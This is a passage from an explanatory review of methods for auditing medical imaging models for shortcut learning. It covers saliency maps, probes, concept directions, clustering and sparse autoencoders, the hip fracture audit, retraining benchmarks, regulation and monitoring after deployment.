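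For tagged images, they compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On their similarity scale, 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high.

| Method | Hand, faulty network | Hand, normal network | Knee, faulty network | Knee, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
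| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The saliency maps mark the tag for both the faulty networks and the normal networks, which ignore it. With SmoothGrad on knee X-rays, there is practically no difference between the two. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, and removing the tag and rerunning the network is a much better test. The blurred background was even harder to detect. For the faulty hand network, no method produced a map with a similarity above 0.21 to the correct one, so even an auditor who suspected the blur could not have confirmed it from the maps.

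### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts a recorded attribute, such as the patient's sex, from the network's internal values for each image. The network stays unchanged. The probe's score measures how well the network encodes the attribute, whereas detectability concerns what a new model can learn from the images. The classifier that recognised the medical centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings was a probe.

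The auditor still has to choose the attributes and decide what counts as a high score. It helps to run the same probe on a network that was never trained to detect the disease. If the attribute is just as easy to recover from that network, training on the disease labels probably did not cause the audited model to encode it.

A probe can show that a network encodes a feature, but not that its predictions rely on it. Suppose a network's last layer holds three values and computes the output by multiplying the value for the medical sign by 1.39, the trace of treatment by 2.20 and the patient's sex by 0. A probe recovers the sex and the trace equally well, even though changing the sex never alters the prediction and changing the trace usually reverses it.

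Brown and colleagues' shortcut test gives stronger evidence than a single probe score because it varies how strongly the model encodes age and measures whether the performance gap between groups changes too. But training a network to encode less about age might also remove medical evidence that varies with age, such as bone density, and that loss could change the gap.

*ShortKit-ML* cites studies that link stronger demographic encoding to larger performance gaps between groups, and weaker encoding to better performance across institutions. If those links hold generally, a hospital choosing between two models with equal internal scores has some reason to prefer the one that encodes less demographic information. But these are associations across models, so they do not show that a particular model uses a patient's race or sex.

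### When detectors disagree

A linear probe can also miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. *ShortKit-ML* therefore applies 13 detectors to a network's embeddings, including probes, clustering methods and fairness measures, and counts how many raise an alarm. Its developers tested seven networks on 2,000 CheXpert X-rays and four on about 1,500 from MIMIC-CXR. They also report the counts without the three detectors that always raise false alarms.

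| Collection | Attribute | Alarms, all 13 detectors | Alarms, remaining 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | sex | 6–8 | 3–5 |
| CheXpert | age, race | 6–7 | 3–4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | sex | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| MIMIC-CXR | age, race | 5 | 2 |

The probes found sex easily but missed race. The developers conclude that the networks encode race in a more scattered or non-linear way, and that an audit based on probes alone could wrongly clear a network. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The five detectors that most often raised alarms on the clinical data include the three unreliable ones and a fourth, Frequency, which also raised an alarm every time on artificial embeddings with 512 dimensions. The embeddings of RAD-DINO, one of the networks tested, have more, 768. For race in MIMIC-CXR, the only reliable evidence may therefore come from one clustering method.

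Age and race also trigger exactly the same detectors in every network, even though age is split at 60 and race is divided into racial groups. The developers attribute this to the yes-or-no thresholds, which hide differences in strength. An auditor would do better to look at each detector's score.

On artificial data, requiring alarms from at least seven of 12 detectors removed every false alarm. Three of the detectors always raise an alarm, so the rule amounts to requiring four of the other nine. It would also have missed the weakest planted differences, which set off only five detectors. Four detectors never raised an alarm, however strong the planted difference, because they depend on how a model learns or predicts, and the artificial embeddings contained no such information.

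As *ShortKit-ML*'s developers acknowledge, agreement between detectors is evidence of encoding, not of reliance or harm.

### Concept directions

An auditor can test whether a network relies on a cue by changing the internal values that represent it and measuring how the output changes. The auditor first records the network's internal values for images with and without the cue, then uses them to calculate a concept direction, the direction in which the values move when the cue is present. A common summary is the TCAV score, the share of images for which a small step in that direction raises the network's output for a given diagnosis. A score near 0.5 means that the step raises the output about as often as it lowers it.

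The direction that best detects a cue can be the wrong one for testing whether the model relies on that cue. Suppose one internal value equals the drain (1 if present, 0 if not) plus the image's contrast, and a second equals the contrast alone. A probe can detect the drain perfectly by subtracting the second value from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1). But adding a drain to the image changes only the first value, so the drain's actual effect is in the direction (1, 0). If the diagnosis depends only on the second value, shifting the internal values along the probe's direction changes the output even though drains have no effect on it, and the auditor would report a shortcut that doesn't exist.

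In this example, subtracting the average values for images without a drain from those for images with one gives the right direction if both groups have the same average contrast. If X-rays with drains also come from blurrier portable machines, the direction will reflect both the drain and the blur. Someone who knows how the hospital takes its X-rays has to choose the comparison images.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this approach on the hand X-rays. When they supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV revealed the faulty networks' reliance on it and raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but it failed for the blur. When they supplied only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints that radiologists examine, they found no statistically significant difference between faulty and normal networks. With so few concepts, this is weak evidence that the networks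 used the anatomy in the same way, but it shows that checking for expected features may not expose an unexpected cue.

### Whether people notice an unsuspected cue

Adebayo and colleagues imitated an auditor who does not know about the tag by comparing the saliency maps of faulty and normal networks on X-rays without one. They conclude that the maps do not reveal the fault, but for three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' maps was only 0.32 to 0.39, so the maps did differ. Even so, an auditor seldom has a normal network for comparison, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight the tag.

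Another experiment ranked the training images by their estimated influence on the network's answer for a test image. When the test image had a tag, many of the most influential training images had it too, which is a useful clue that the network relies on the tag. But an auditor would have to pick a tagged test image to see this. The faulty networks could even look better than sound ones on a common check, which measures how many of the influential images come from the correct class.

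The more direct evidence is an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group received a warning about possible shortcuts and the other did not. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
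|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the faulty network. When people were warned, only those who saw the concept test rejected it. People who saw saliency maps or concept tests did rate the faulty network a point lower than the normal one. That difference might prompt a careful auditor to investigate, but a median rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using the network.

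The networks in this experiment identified dog breeds, and a radiologist looking at X-rays might do better or worse. The researchers also planted cues for which they knew what a correct explanation would look like, and real cues can be much less tidy. Still, *Post hoc Explanations* makes a strong case that an auditor should not treat an ordinary-looking explanation as evidence that a network has no shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, proposing in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown correlations.

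### Clustering explanations across many cases

A reviewer who looks at maps one by one can easily miss a cue that appears in a small share of the images. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy; Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) groups the maps of a whole dataset by similarity. The reviewer then examines the unusual groups to find what their images share. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) reports that SpRAy revealed a network was using photographers' watermarks to recognise horses.

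The method works best when a cue appears in the same place in every image. Pahde and colleagues therefore also cluster images by how important each of the network's internal values is to its output. They calculate this importance by working backwards from the output score, dividing it among the values in each layer. If the network uses the same internal values to detect rulers wherever they appear, images with rulers can form a group even though their maps look different.

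This is the first step of a procedure called Reveal2Revise:

- Cluster the explanations and have experts decide which unusual groups reflect a misleading cue.
- Calculate a concept direction for the cue from the images in such a group.
- Score all other images by how far their internal values lie along that direction, check the highest-scoring ones by eye, and recalculate the direction from the corrected labels.
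- Correct the network and test it again.

Pahde and colleagues tried it on skin images, pictures of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart tracings. In one experiment, they added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to 20% of the melanoma images. Clustering the maps of the melanoma images revealed the circle but did not group the images with rulers, while clustering the internal values revealed both.

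Another search grouped the internal values by how the network used them and found some that responded to a bluish tint. An expert has to interpret such a finding, because a blue colour can come from the camera or be a real sign of melanoma. Unusual groups can also reflect medically valid evidence that the network rarely needs.

Shortcuts that a network uses most of the time are a more serious problem for an audit, because they won't look unusual. When the researchers added noise to half of the heart tracings from patients with thickened heart muscle, the noisy tracings formed a clear group but did not stand out as outliers. In the two-cue example, 900 of the 1,000 ill patients have the trace of treatment, so a search for unusual cases among them would be more likely to pick out the 100 untreated patients. The reviewer should therefore examine the large, ordinary-looking groups too.

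The third step is useful even if the auditor never corrects the network. It detected rulers in skin images and pacemakers in chest X-rays that the existing labels had missed, so auditors can use it to add the missing labels for a subgroup evaluation. The choice of layer matters, since directions from early layers failed to detect pacemakers.

A perturbation check confirmed that one of the skin networks relied on the black circle. Adding the circle to every test image lowered accuracy from 87% to 28% and raised the share of non-melanoma lesions that the network classified as melanoma from 2% to 85%. One of the corrections subtracts the circle's direction from the network's internal values when an image appears to contain the circle. This raised accuracy on the altered images to 60%, recovering just over half of the lost accuracy, and left accuracy on the original images at 87%.

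These experiments are encouraging, but Adebayo's objection still applies. The researchers had planted some of the artefacts and knew of others from earlier work, so they knew what to look for, like the people who had received a warning. A fairer test would be to give the clusters to reviewers who did not know what the images contained.

### Sparse autoencoders and automatic reviewers

Concept directions require example images, and a single internal value often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these mixtures without labels. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the first network's internal values from a large dictionary of features while using only a few of them at a time:

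internal values ≈ (strength of feature 1 × direction of feature 1) + (strength of feature 2 × direction of feature 2) + …

The auditor gets a long list of unnamed features and the images that activate each one. Someone then has to work out what each feature represents and whether the model should use it.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire gave that job to a language model. They trained a classifier for collapsed lungs on RAD-DINO embeddings. All 576 training X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, and none of the 576 others did, so the drain predicted the label perfectly.

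Their sparse autoencoder had 12,288 features and used 64 at a time. The researchers kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups of training X-rays and had Claude Opus 5.5 describe each one and score it from 0 to 10. Under one prompt, the score reflected whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and under the other, whether it marked a cue that was not itself evidence of a collapsed lung. Under the second prompt, 38 features scored at least 8. Some marked drains, and others marked heart monitor leads, text printed on the X-ray or the edge of the image.

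The researchers used the selected features to sort another 600 X-rays into those that seemed to contain the cues and those that did not. They calculated eight directions in the embeddings from the differences between the two groups, then retrained the classifier with a penalty for changing its output along those directions. This could reduce only the classifier's reliance on the drains. The embeddings still encoded the drains as before, because RAD-DINO did not change.

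The researchers measured accuracy for each combination of collapsed lung and drain and reported the lowest, which was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on data balanced for drains. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result. The eight directions also captured almost all of the drain direction that the researchers had separately calculated from drain labels (0.98, where 1 is complete). Eight random directions would capture only about 0.10, so the search did find the drains.

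It is less clear whether the method could find a cue nobody anticipated. The general prompt included an instruction to look for medical equipment, and drains are a well-known shortcut that was probably described in the language model's training data. The language model was not given any drain labels, but the researchers had used them to balance the 600 X-rays and to choose the best settings. A hospital that had never thought of drains could not use drain labels for either step.

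The accuracy figures are also imprecise. Each test group had only 25 patients, so the 95% confidence interval for 56% runs from about 37% to 73%. Random guessing would be right half the time in each group, so even the balanced classifier did poorly on its hardest cases.

The list of features may be the most useful result for an audit. A radiologist could read the 38 short descriptions in a few minutes, look at example images for the surprising ones, and choose which cues to test by editing X-rays or collecting new X-rays. The list could omit a cue that the autoencoder did not separate, or one that the language model misclassified as medical evidence.

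### Explanation as a condition of clinical use

Researchers disagree about whether hospitals should require an explanation before using a model. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee favour such a requirement, while Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues were sceptical in 2021.

The COVID-19 detectors are a good argument for the requirement. The external test revealed a problem but not its cause, and without saliency maps the researchers might not have known to swap the laterality markers.

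The argument against the requirement is that a developer could meet it with a map that proves very little. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a map can highlight a tag that the network ignores and miss a blur that it depends on. A doctor who sees the lungs highlighted for one patient may trust a wrong diagnosis more, even though the network might be responding to the brightness of the image there. It seems reasonable to expect developers to search for shortcuts with these methods, but a hospital should ask for the results of the follow-up tests, including which cues the developers changed, in how many patients, and how often the diagnosis changed as a result.

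For tabular records, a hospital can demand more, because developers can build models that people can read directly, such as Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model. Clinicians still have to judge what they read, as they did with the asthma rule.

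## Carrying out an audit and acting on it

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for planning follow-up tests, running them and deciding what to do about the results. The procedure is adapted from a general framework for auditing AI within a company. It divides the work between the developer, who can change the model, and the hospital, which can change only how staff use it.

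Their definition of an error suits shortcuts well because it includes correct answers that a model reaches in a clearly flawed way. It includes them because such a model is likely to make mistakes later. By this definition, the pneumonia model's asthma rule was an error even while its predictions were right.

### The five stages

| Stage | Developer | Hospital | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | defines the intended use | checks that this use fits its own and defines the benefit it wants | statements of intended use and impact |
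| Mapping | lists known risks of the model and its data | maps the care before and after the model's output | ranked list of risks |
| Collecting materials | describes the training and test data, supplies earlier results | describes its own data | documents, data and access to the model |
| Testing | reviews errors, tests subgroups, alters inputs | does the same as far as its access allows | test results |
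| Reflection | retrains the model, or changes its threshold or intended use | adds supervision, limits use or withdraws the model | summary report and plan for the next audit |

Scoping covers both what the model detects and what staff will do with its output. For a hip fracture model, a positive result might lead to admission under an orthopaedic team, and the hospital might hope for faster surgery and fewer extra scans. Another hospital could use the same model for a different purpose and so define failure differently.

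For the mapping stage, Liu and colleagues borrow failure modes and effects analysis from engineering. The auditors list what could go wrong and score each failure for its severity, its frequency and how easily staff would notice it. In the hip fracture audit, they scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4, where a severity of 4 meant possible injury or death and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. They left out the detection score because staff could not easily have detected most of the failures. The combined score ranks the risks but does not measure safety. The analysis also covers only failures that someone has thought of, so a dataset audit is useful for adding cues to the list.

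Liu and colleagues give access to the full training data a low priority, partly because errors on training cases are a poor guide to errors in use. They think a written description of the data is more practical. A description is not enough to find unanticipated correlations, because developers can describe only what they know about. Someone also has to run a dataset audit on the actual data. The developer could run it and give the hospital the ranking without releasing any records.

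The testing stage has three parts:

- Auditors review the model's errors and look for patterns.
- They measure performance in subgroups, including ones that need new labels, such as X-rays with chest drains.
- They alter inputs, as in the marker swaps on COVID-19 X-rays.

Because shortcuts mostly produce correct answers, the auditor should also alter inputs that the model gets right.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the intended use and decide what to change. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting errors to regulators even when staff caught them in time, because another hospital may lack the same safeguard. They leave open who should conduct the audit, which takes clinical and computing skills that medical schools do not teach together. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists recommends that each imaging department appoint a radiologist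 with the skills to audit its AI systems regularly.

### The hip fracture audit

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, used this procedure to audit the fracture model by Gale and colleagues that had kept its AUC of 0.99 on matched patients. Several of the auditors had built the model, so the audit was not independent. The training data were 45,786 hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, 11% of them with a fracture. The researchers excluded hips with metal implants.

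#### The reader study

The researchers first compared the model with five radiologists on 200 hips with fractures and 200 without, all from emergency patients at the same hospital. The model's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. The radiologists could answer "definitely fracture", "no fracture" or one of two intermediate options that called for another scan. The main analysis counted only "definitely fracture" as positive. When the researchers also counted "likely fracture", the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, with a confidence interval that included the model's AUC. The researchers prefer the main analysis because an uncertain reading delays surgery. The second analysis suggests that the model did better largely because it gave definite answers.

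#### A threshold that did not transfer

Next, the researchers tested the model on 81 hip X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them with a fracture.

| Test set | Threshold | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, reader study | 0.62 | 0.994 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Adelaide, all 4,577 test X-rays | 0.62 | 0.994 | 94.5% | 99.1% |
| Stanford | 0.62 | 0.980 | 75.0% | 100% |
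| Stanford, new threshold | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 97.4% | 87.8% |

The AUC hardly changed, but with the original threshold the model missed ten of the 40 fractures, which the researchers say would have made it unusable at Stanford. Chance probably doesn't explain the misses, since the 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity of 30 out of 40 runs from about 60% to 86%. They restored the sensitivity by lowering the threshold to 0.0001, but they chose this value using the same 81 X-rays, so it might work less well on new ones.

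*Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021), a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the study, calls the result unexplained and argues that a model with a stable AUC should also have a fairly stable sensitivity. That does not follow, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score at Stanford were much lower, the order could stay the same while many fractures fell below 0.62. The cause of the lower scores is still unknown. Stanford may process its images differently, or the model may have relied on a cue that accompanied fractures in Adelaide but was missing at Stanford. The researchers tested neither explanation.

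#### Unexpected failures

The audit began with subgroups defined in advance. The model did about equally well for men and women. It did slightly worse for patients over 80, but so did the radiologists. A radiologist had also classified the fractures by position and severity, and the radiologists beat the model only on subtle fractures (0.982 to 0.964), of which there were only nine. The researchers had no data on race.

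A radiologist then examined the model's ten errors in the reader study, nine missed fractures and one false alarm, and noticed that several involved abnormal bones or joints. Relabelling all 400 X-rays identified six such hips, some with Paget's disease, which disturbs the structure of bone. The model was wrong on three of the six (50%), compared with 2.5% of all cases, and one of those three errors was the false alarm.

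With six cases, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. About one in 4,600 random groups of six would contain at least three of the ten errors. But that figure overstates the evidence, because the radiologist defined the group after seeing the errors and could have picked out many other features. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues present the finding as a lead to follow up, not as a statistical result.

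One missed fracture was so badly displaced that the error surprised the researchers. Saliency maps suggested that the model relied mainly on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck, where radiologists look for a smooth curve called Shenton's line. The outer edge seemed to have little influence on the model's output, even where the break was obvious. In the missed case, the broken pieces happened to form a plausible unbroken curve. The model may therefore have used a real medical sign without using other evidence, although the researchers say that little can be concluded from one case.

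The audit identified conditions for using the model, although it did not establish that the model used a shortcut. A new hospital would have to set its own threshold. Staff would have to monitor results for patients with deformed hips, and the developers might have to exclude such patients if further cases confirmed the problem. The researchers planned a randomised trial as the next step.

### From a suspected cue to a decision

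Auditors should confirm a suspicion on new data before anyone changes the model. If abnormal hips are as common in the other 4,177 Adelaide test X-rays as in the reader study, those X-rays should include about 60 more. That many cases would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 50% from one of 2.5%, if someone labels the hips without seeing the model's answers.

The next step is to measure how much the model relies on the cue by changing only the cue or, if that is impossible, by comparing matched patients with and without it. If changing the cue does not change the model's output, the affected patients may simply be harder to diagnose.

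The auditor then estimates the harm at the hospital that will use the model. At the original hospital in the two-cue example, a model that used only the medical sign would find 80 of the 100 ill patients whom the two-cue model misses. At the hospital that treats half of its patients whether or not they are ill, 500 of every 1,000 ill patients lack the trace, and the sign alone would find 400. The model relies on the trace equally at both hospitals, but the harm is five times as great at the second. (At the first hospital, the sign-only model would miss 180 of the 900 treated patients, but their doctors have already acted.)

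The choice of remedy depends on these results. Changing the threshold is the quickest. At the first hospital, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 would catch the 80 untreated patients who have the sign, but would also cause 180 more false alarms. Hospitals can remove some cues at the source. Liu and colleagues suggest standardising the laterality markers on X-rays or adding them digitally.

Restricting the model works if staff can recognise the affected patients before the model runs, as they might with deformed hips. It would not help with the collapsed lung model, because the patients without drains are the ones who need the diagnosis. Liu and colleagues also warn that excluding a group of patients can leave them with worse care than everyone else.

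If the harm is small and staff can easily catch the errors, the hospital can keep using the model with closer supervision. If the harm is serious and nobody can reduce it, the hospital has to withdraw the model, though withdrawing it suddenly can also harm patients when staff depend on it.

### How reliably retraining removes a shortcut

Two benchmark studies from 2026 compare methods of retraining. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to detect effusions on chest X-rays. In 95% of the training images, the patient was either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. They then reversed this link in a test set. In a second experiment, they used an artificial image filter as the cue, adding it to retinal scans that showed drusen, which are deposits under the retina.

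The simplest correction, rebalancing, repeats cases from the rare groups until the cue no longer predicts the label. Adversarial training penalises a network if a second classifier can recover the cue from its internal values. The other methods divide the internal values into one part for the disease and one for the cue, and penalise any statistical dependence between the two. These are some of the AUCs:

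| Correction | Chest X-rays, standard test | Chest X-rays, link reversed | Retinal scans, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| separation by distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| the same, with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| separation by mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

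On the chest X-rays, rebalancing did nearly as well as the best method, while distance correlation without rebalancing barely helped. A hospital therefore can't assume that a retrained model is safe just because the developer used a published correction, and it has to see the results of a new test.

After rebalancing, the network relied much less on patients' sex but still encoded much of the information about it. A simple classifier could identify a patient's sex from the internal values meant for the disease 67% of the time, compared with 85% without correction and 54% with the combined method.

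These experiments were favourable to the corrections because Müller and Berens knew the cue and had a label for it on every training image. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested harder conditions. In the most severe, they used 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the cue matched the class label in 98% of them. Each rare group had only eight training images and two validation images. With two images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so developers can hardly tell which version of a retrained model is best. Delzer and Bender conclude that choosing between versions is unreliable under these conditions.

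The researchers compared five corrections on five datasets, including pathology slides in which the stain colour differed between two hospitals. Four of the corrections require labels showing which images contain the cue. The researchers ran these four once with the true labels and once with labels derived from SpRAy's clusters of saliency maps. They found that SpRAy performed poorly when the cue was complex or the rare groups were very small.

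The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which does not need these labels. It alters images until the model's prediction changes, and an expert then checks whether the disease has changed too. If only the cue has changed, the altered image keeps its original label and goes into the training data. The method is promising for unanticipated correlations because the expert does not have to name the cue beforehand. But Bender helped develop it, so a test by another group would be more convincing.

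Retraining is fairly reliable when developers know the cue, can label it and have enough cases in which the cue appears without the disease or the disease without the cue. Even then, they should repeat the whole audit, not just the test for that cue. When researchers blocked one cue in the knee X-ray study, the network learned to use another.

### What the rules require

According to Oakden-Rayner, in 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let companies sell low- and medium-risk AI systems without a randomised trial but required them to monitor the systems afterwards. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that developers describe their data, report performance in subgroups and plan how to monitor the device. FDA guidance does not bind companies, even in final form.

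The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they need approval from an outside body. Their developers must examine their data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and must monitor the devices in use. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

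Reporting standards list what researchers should include in a paper. TRIPOD+AI (2024), for prediction models, lists performance in key subgroups. STARD-AI (2025), for studies of diagnostic accuracy, lists details of the datasets and possible bias. Liu and colleagues note that SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, for clinical trials, include an analysis of errors as a minimum.

None of these specifies a search for correlations that nobody has listed. The AI Act comes closest, because a thorough examination of the data for bias could include such a search. But a developer could probably argue that checking age, sex and ethnicity was enough. The standards could also leave a shortcut undiscovered, since a paper can report every subgroup its authors thought of and omit the one that would reveal it.

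### What developers do

Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, and analysed 37 of them in detail. They conclude that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them. This conclusion is an informed judgement, because their review set out to collect methods and not to count how often developers use them.

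Older evidence also suggests that testing is often limited. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite a 2019 review in which only about a third of studies included external validation. They found six relevant earlier studies on detecting hip fractures, none of which had investigated unexpected behaviour, and they knew of no published audit of any medical AI system. Practice may have improved, but audits that go beyond the standard tests still seem uncommon.

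### Monitoring after deployment

Once a model is in use, its performance is harder to measure because the correct answers arrive late or not at all. The Adelaide researchers labelled their test X-rays by combining radiology reports, later scans and surgical records over at least six months. A hospital that monitored the model this way would wait at least six months to learn how well it had worked. Liu and colleagues suggest using adverse event reports and staff feedback in the meantime, while making clear how incomplete these are.

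Staff can also monitor the share of X-rays the model flags, which requires no labels. If 14% of X-rays show a fracture, as in the Adelaide test set, the model would flag about 14% if it performed as it did on the Adelaide data, but only 10.5% if it performed as it did on the Stanford data. Over 1,000 X-rays, chance would seldom move the share by more than about two percentage points, so a drop to 10.5% would stand out. The drop could also mean that fewer patients had fractures that month, so it is a reason to check the model but does not prove that the model has failed. This method will not detect a shortcut that keeps working.

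Using a model can change the labels. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would die without extra care, and the extra care saves 20 of those 40. Because the extra care worked, the records show 20 deaths, and only 20% of the alarms appear correct instead of 40%. If developers retrain the model on these records, it will learn to predict a lower risk for such patients, which is how the asthma rule arose.

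The opposite can happen with a diagnosis. If the model misses a fracture and the patient goes home, the fracture will go unrecorded unless the patient returns or someone looks at the X-ray again. The missed case then counts as a correct answer, and the model's measured sensitivity is too high.

To limit both problems, the hospital can record what staff did after each output and have radiologists reread a random sample of the X-rays that the model did not flag. If the model performs as it did in Adelaide, 300 unflagged X-rays would contain about three fractures, compared with about 12 if it performs as it did at Stanford. The radiologists should not see the model's output or the original report. For a model that predicts deaths, rereading does not help, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the extra care. The hospital can instead run the model for a while before staff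 see its output, which provides outcomes that the model has not influenced.

Liu and colleagues also recommend agreeing in advance on a hard stop, a minimum level of performance below which the hospital immediately takes the model out of use. This spares staff from negotiating the limit when they already depend on the model. For shortcuts, the hospital should set a separate limit for patients who have the cue without the disease or the disease without the cue.
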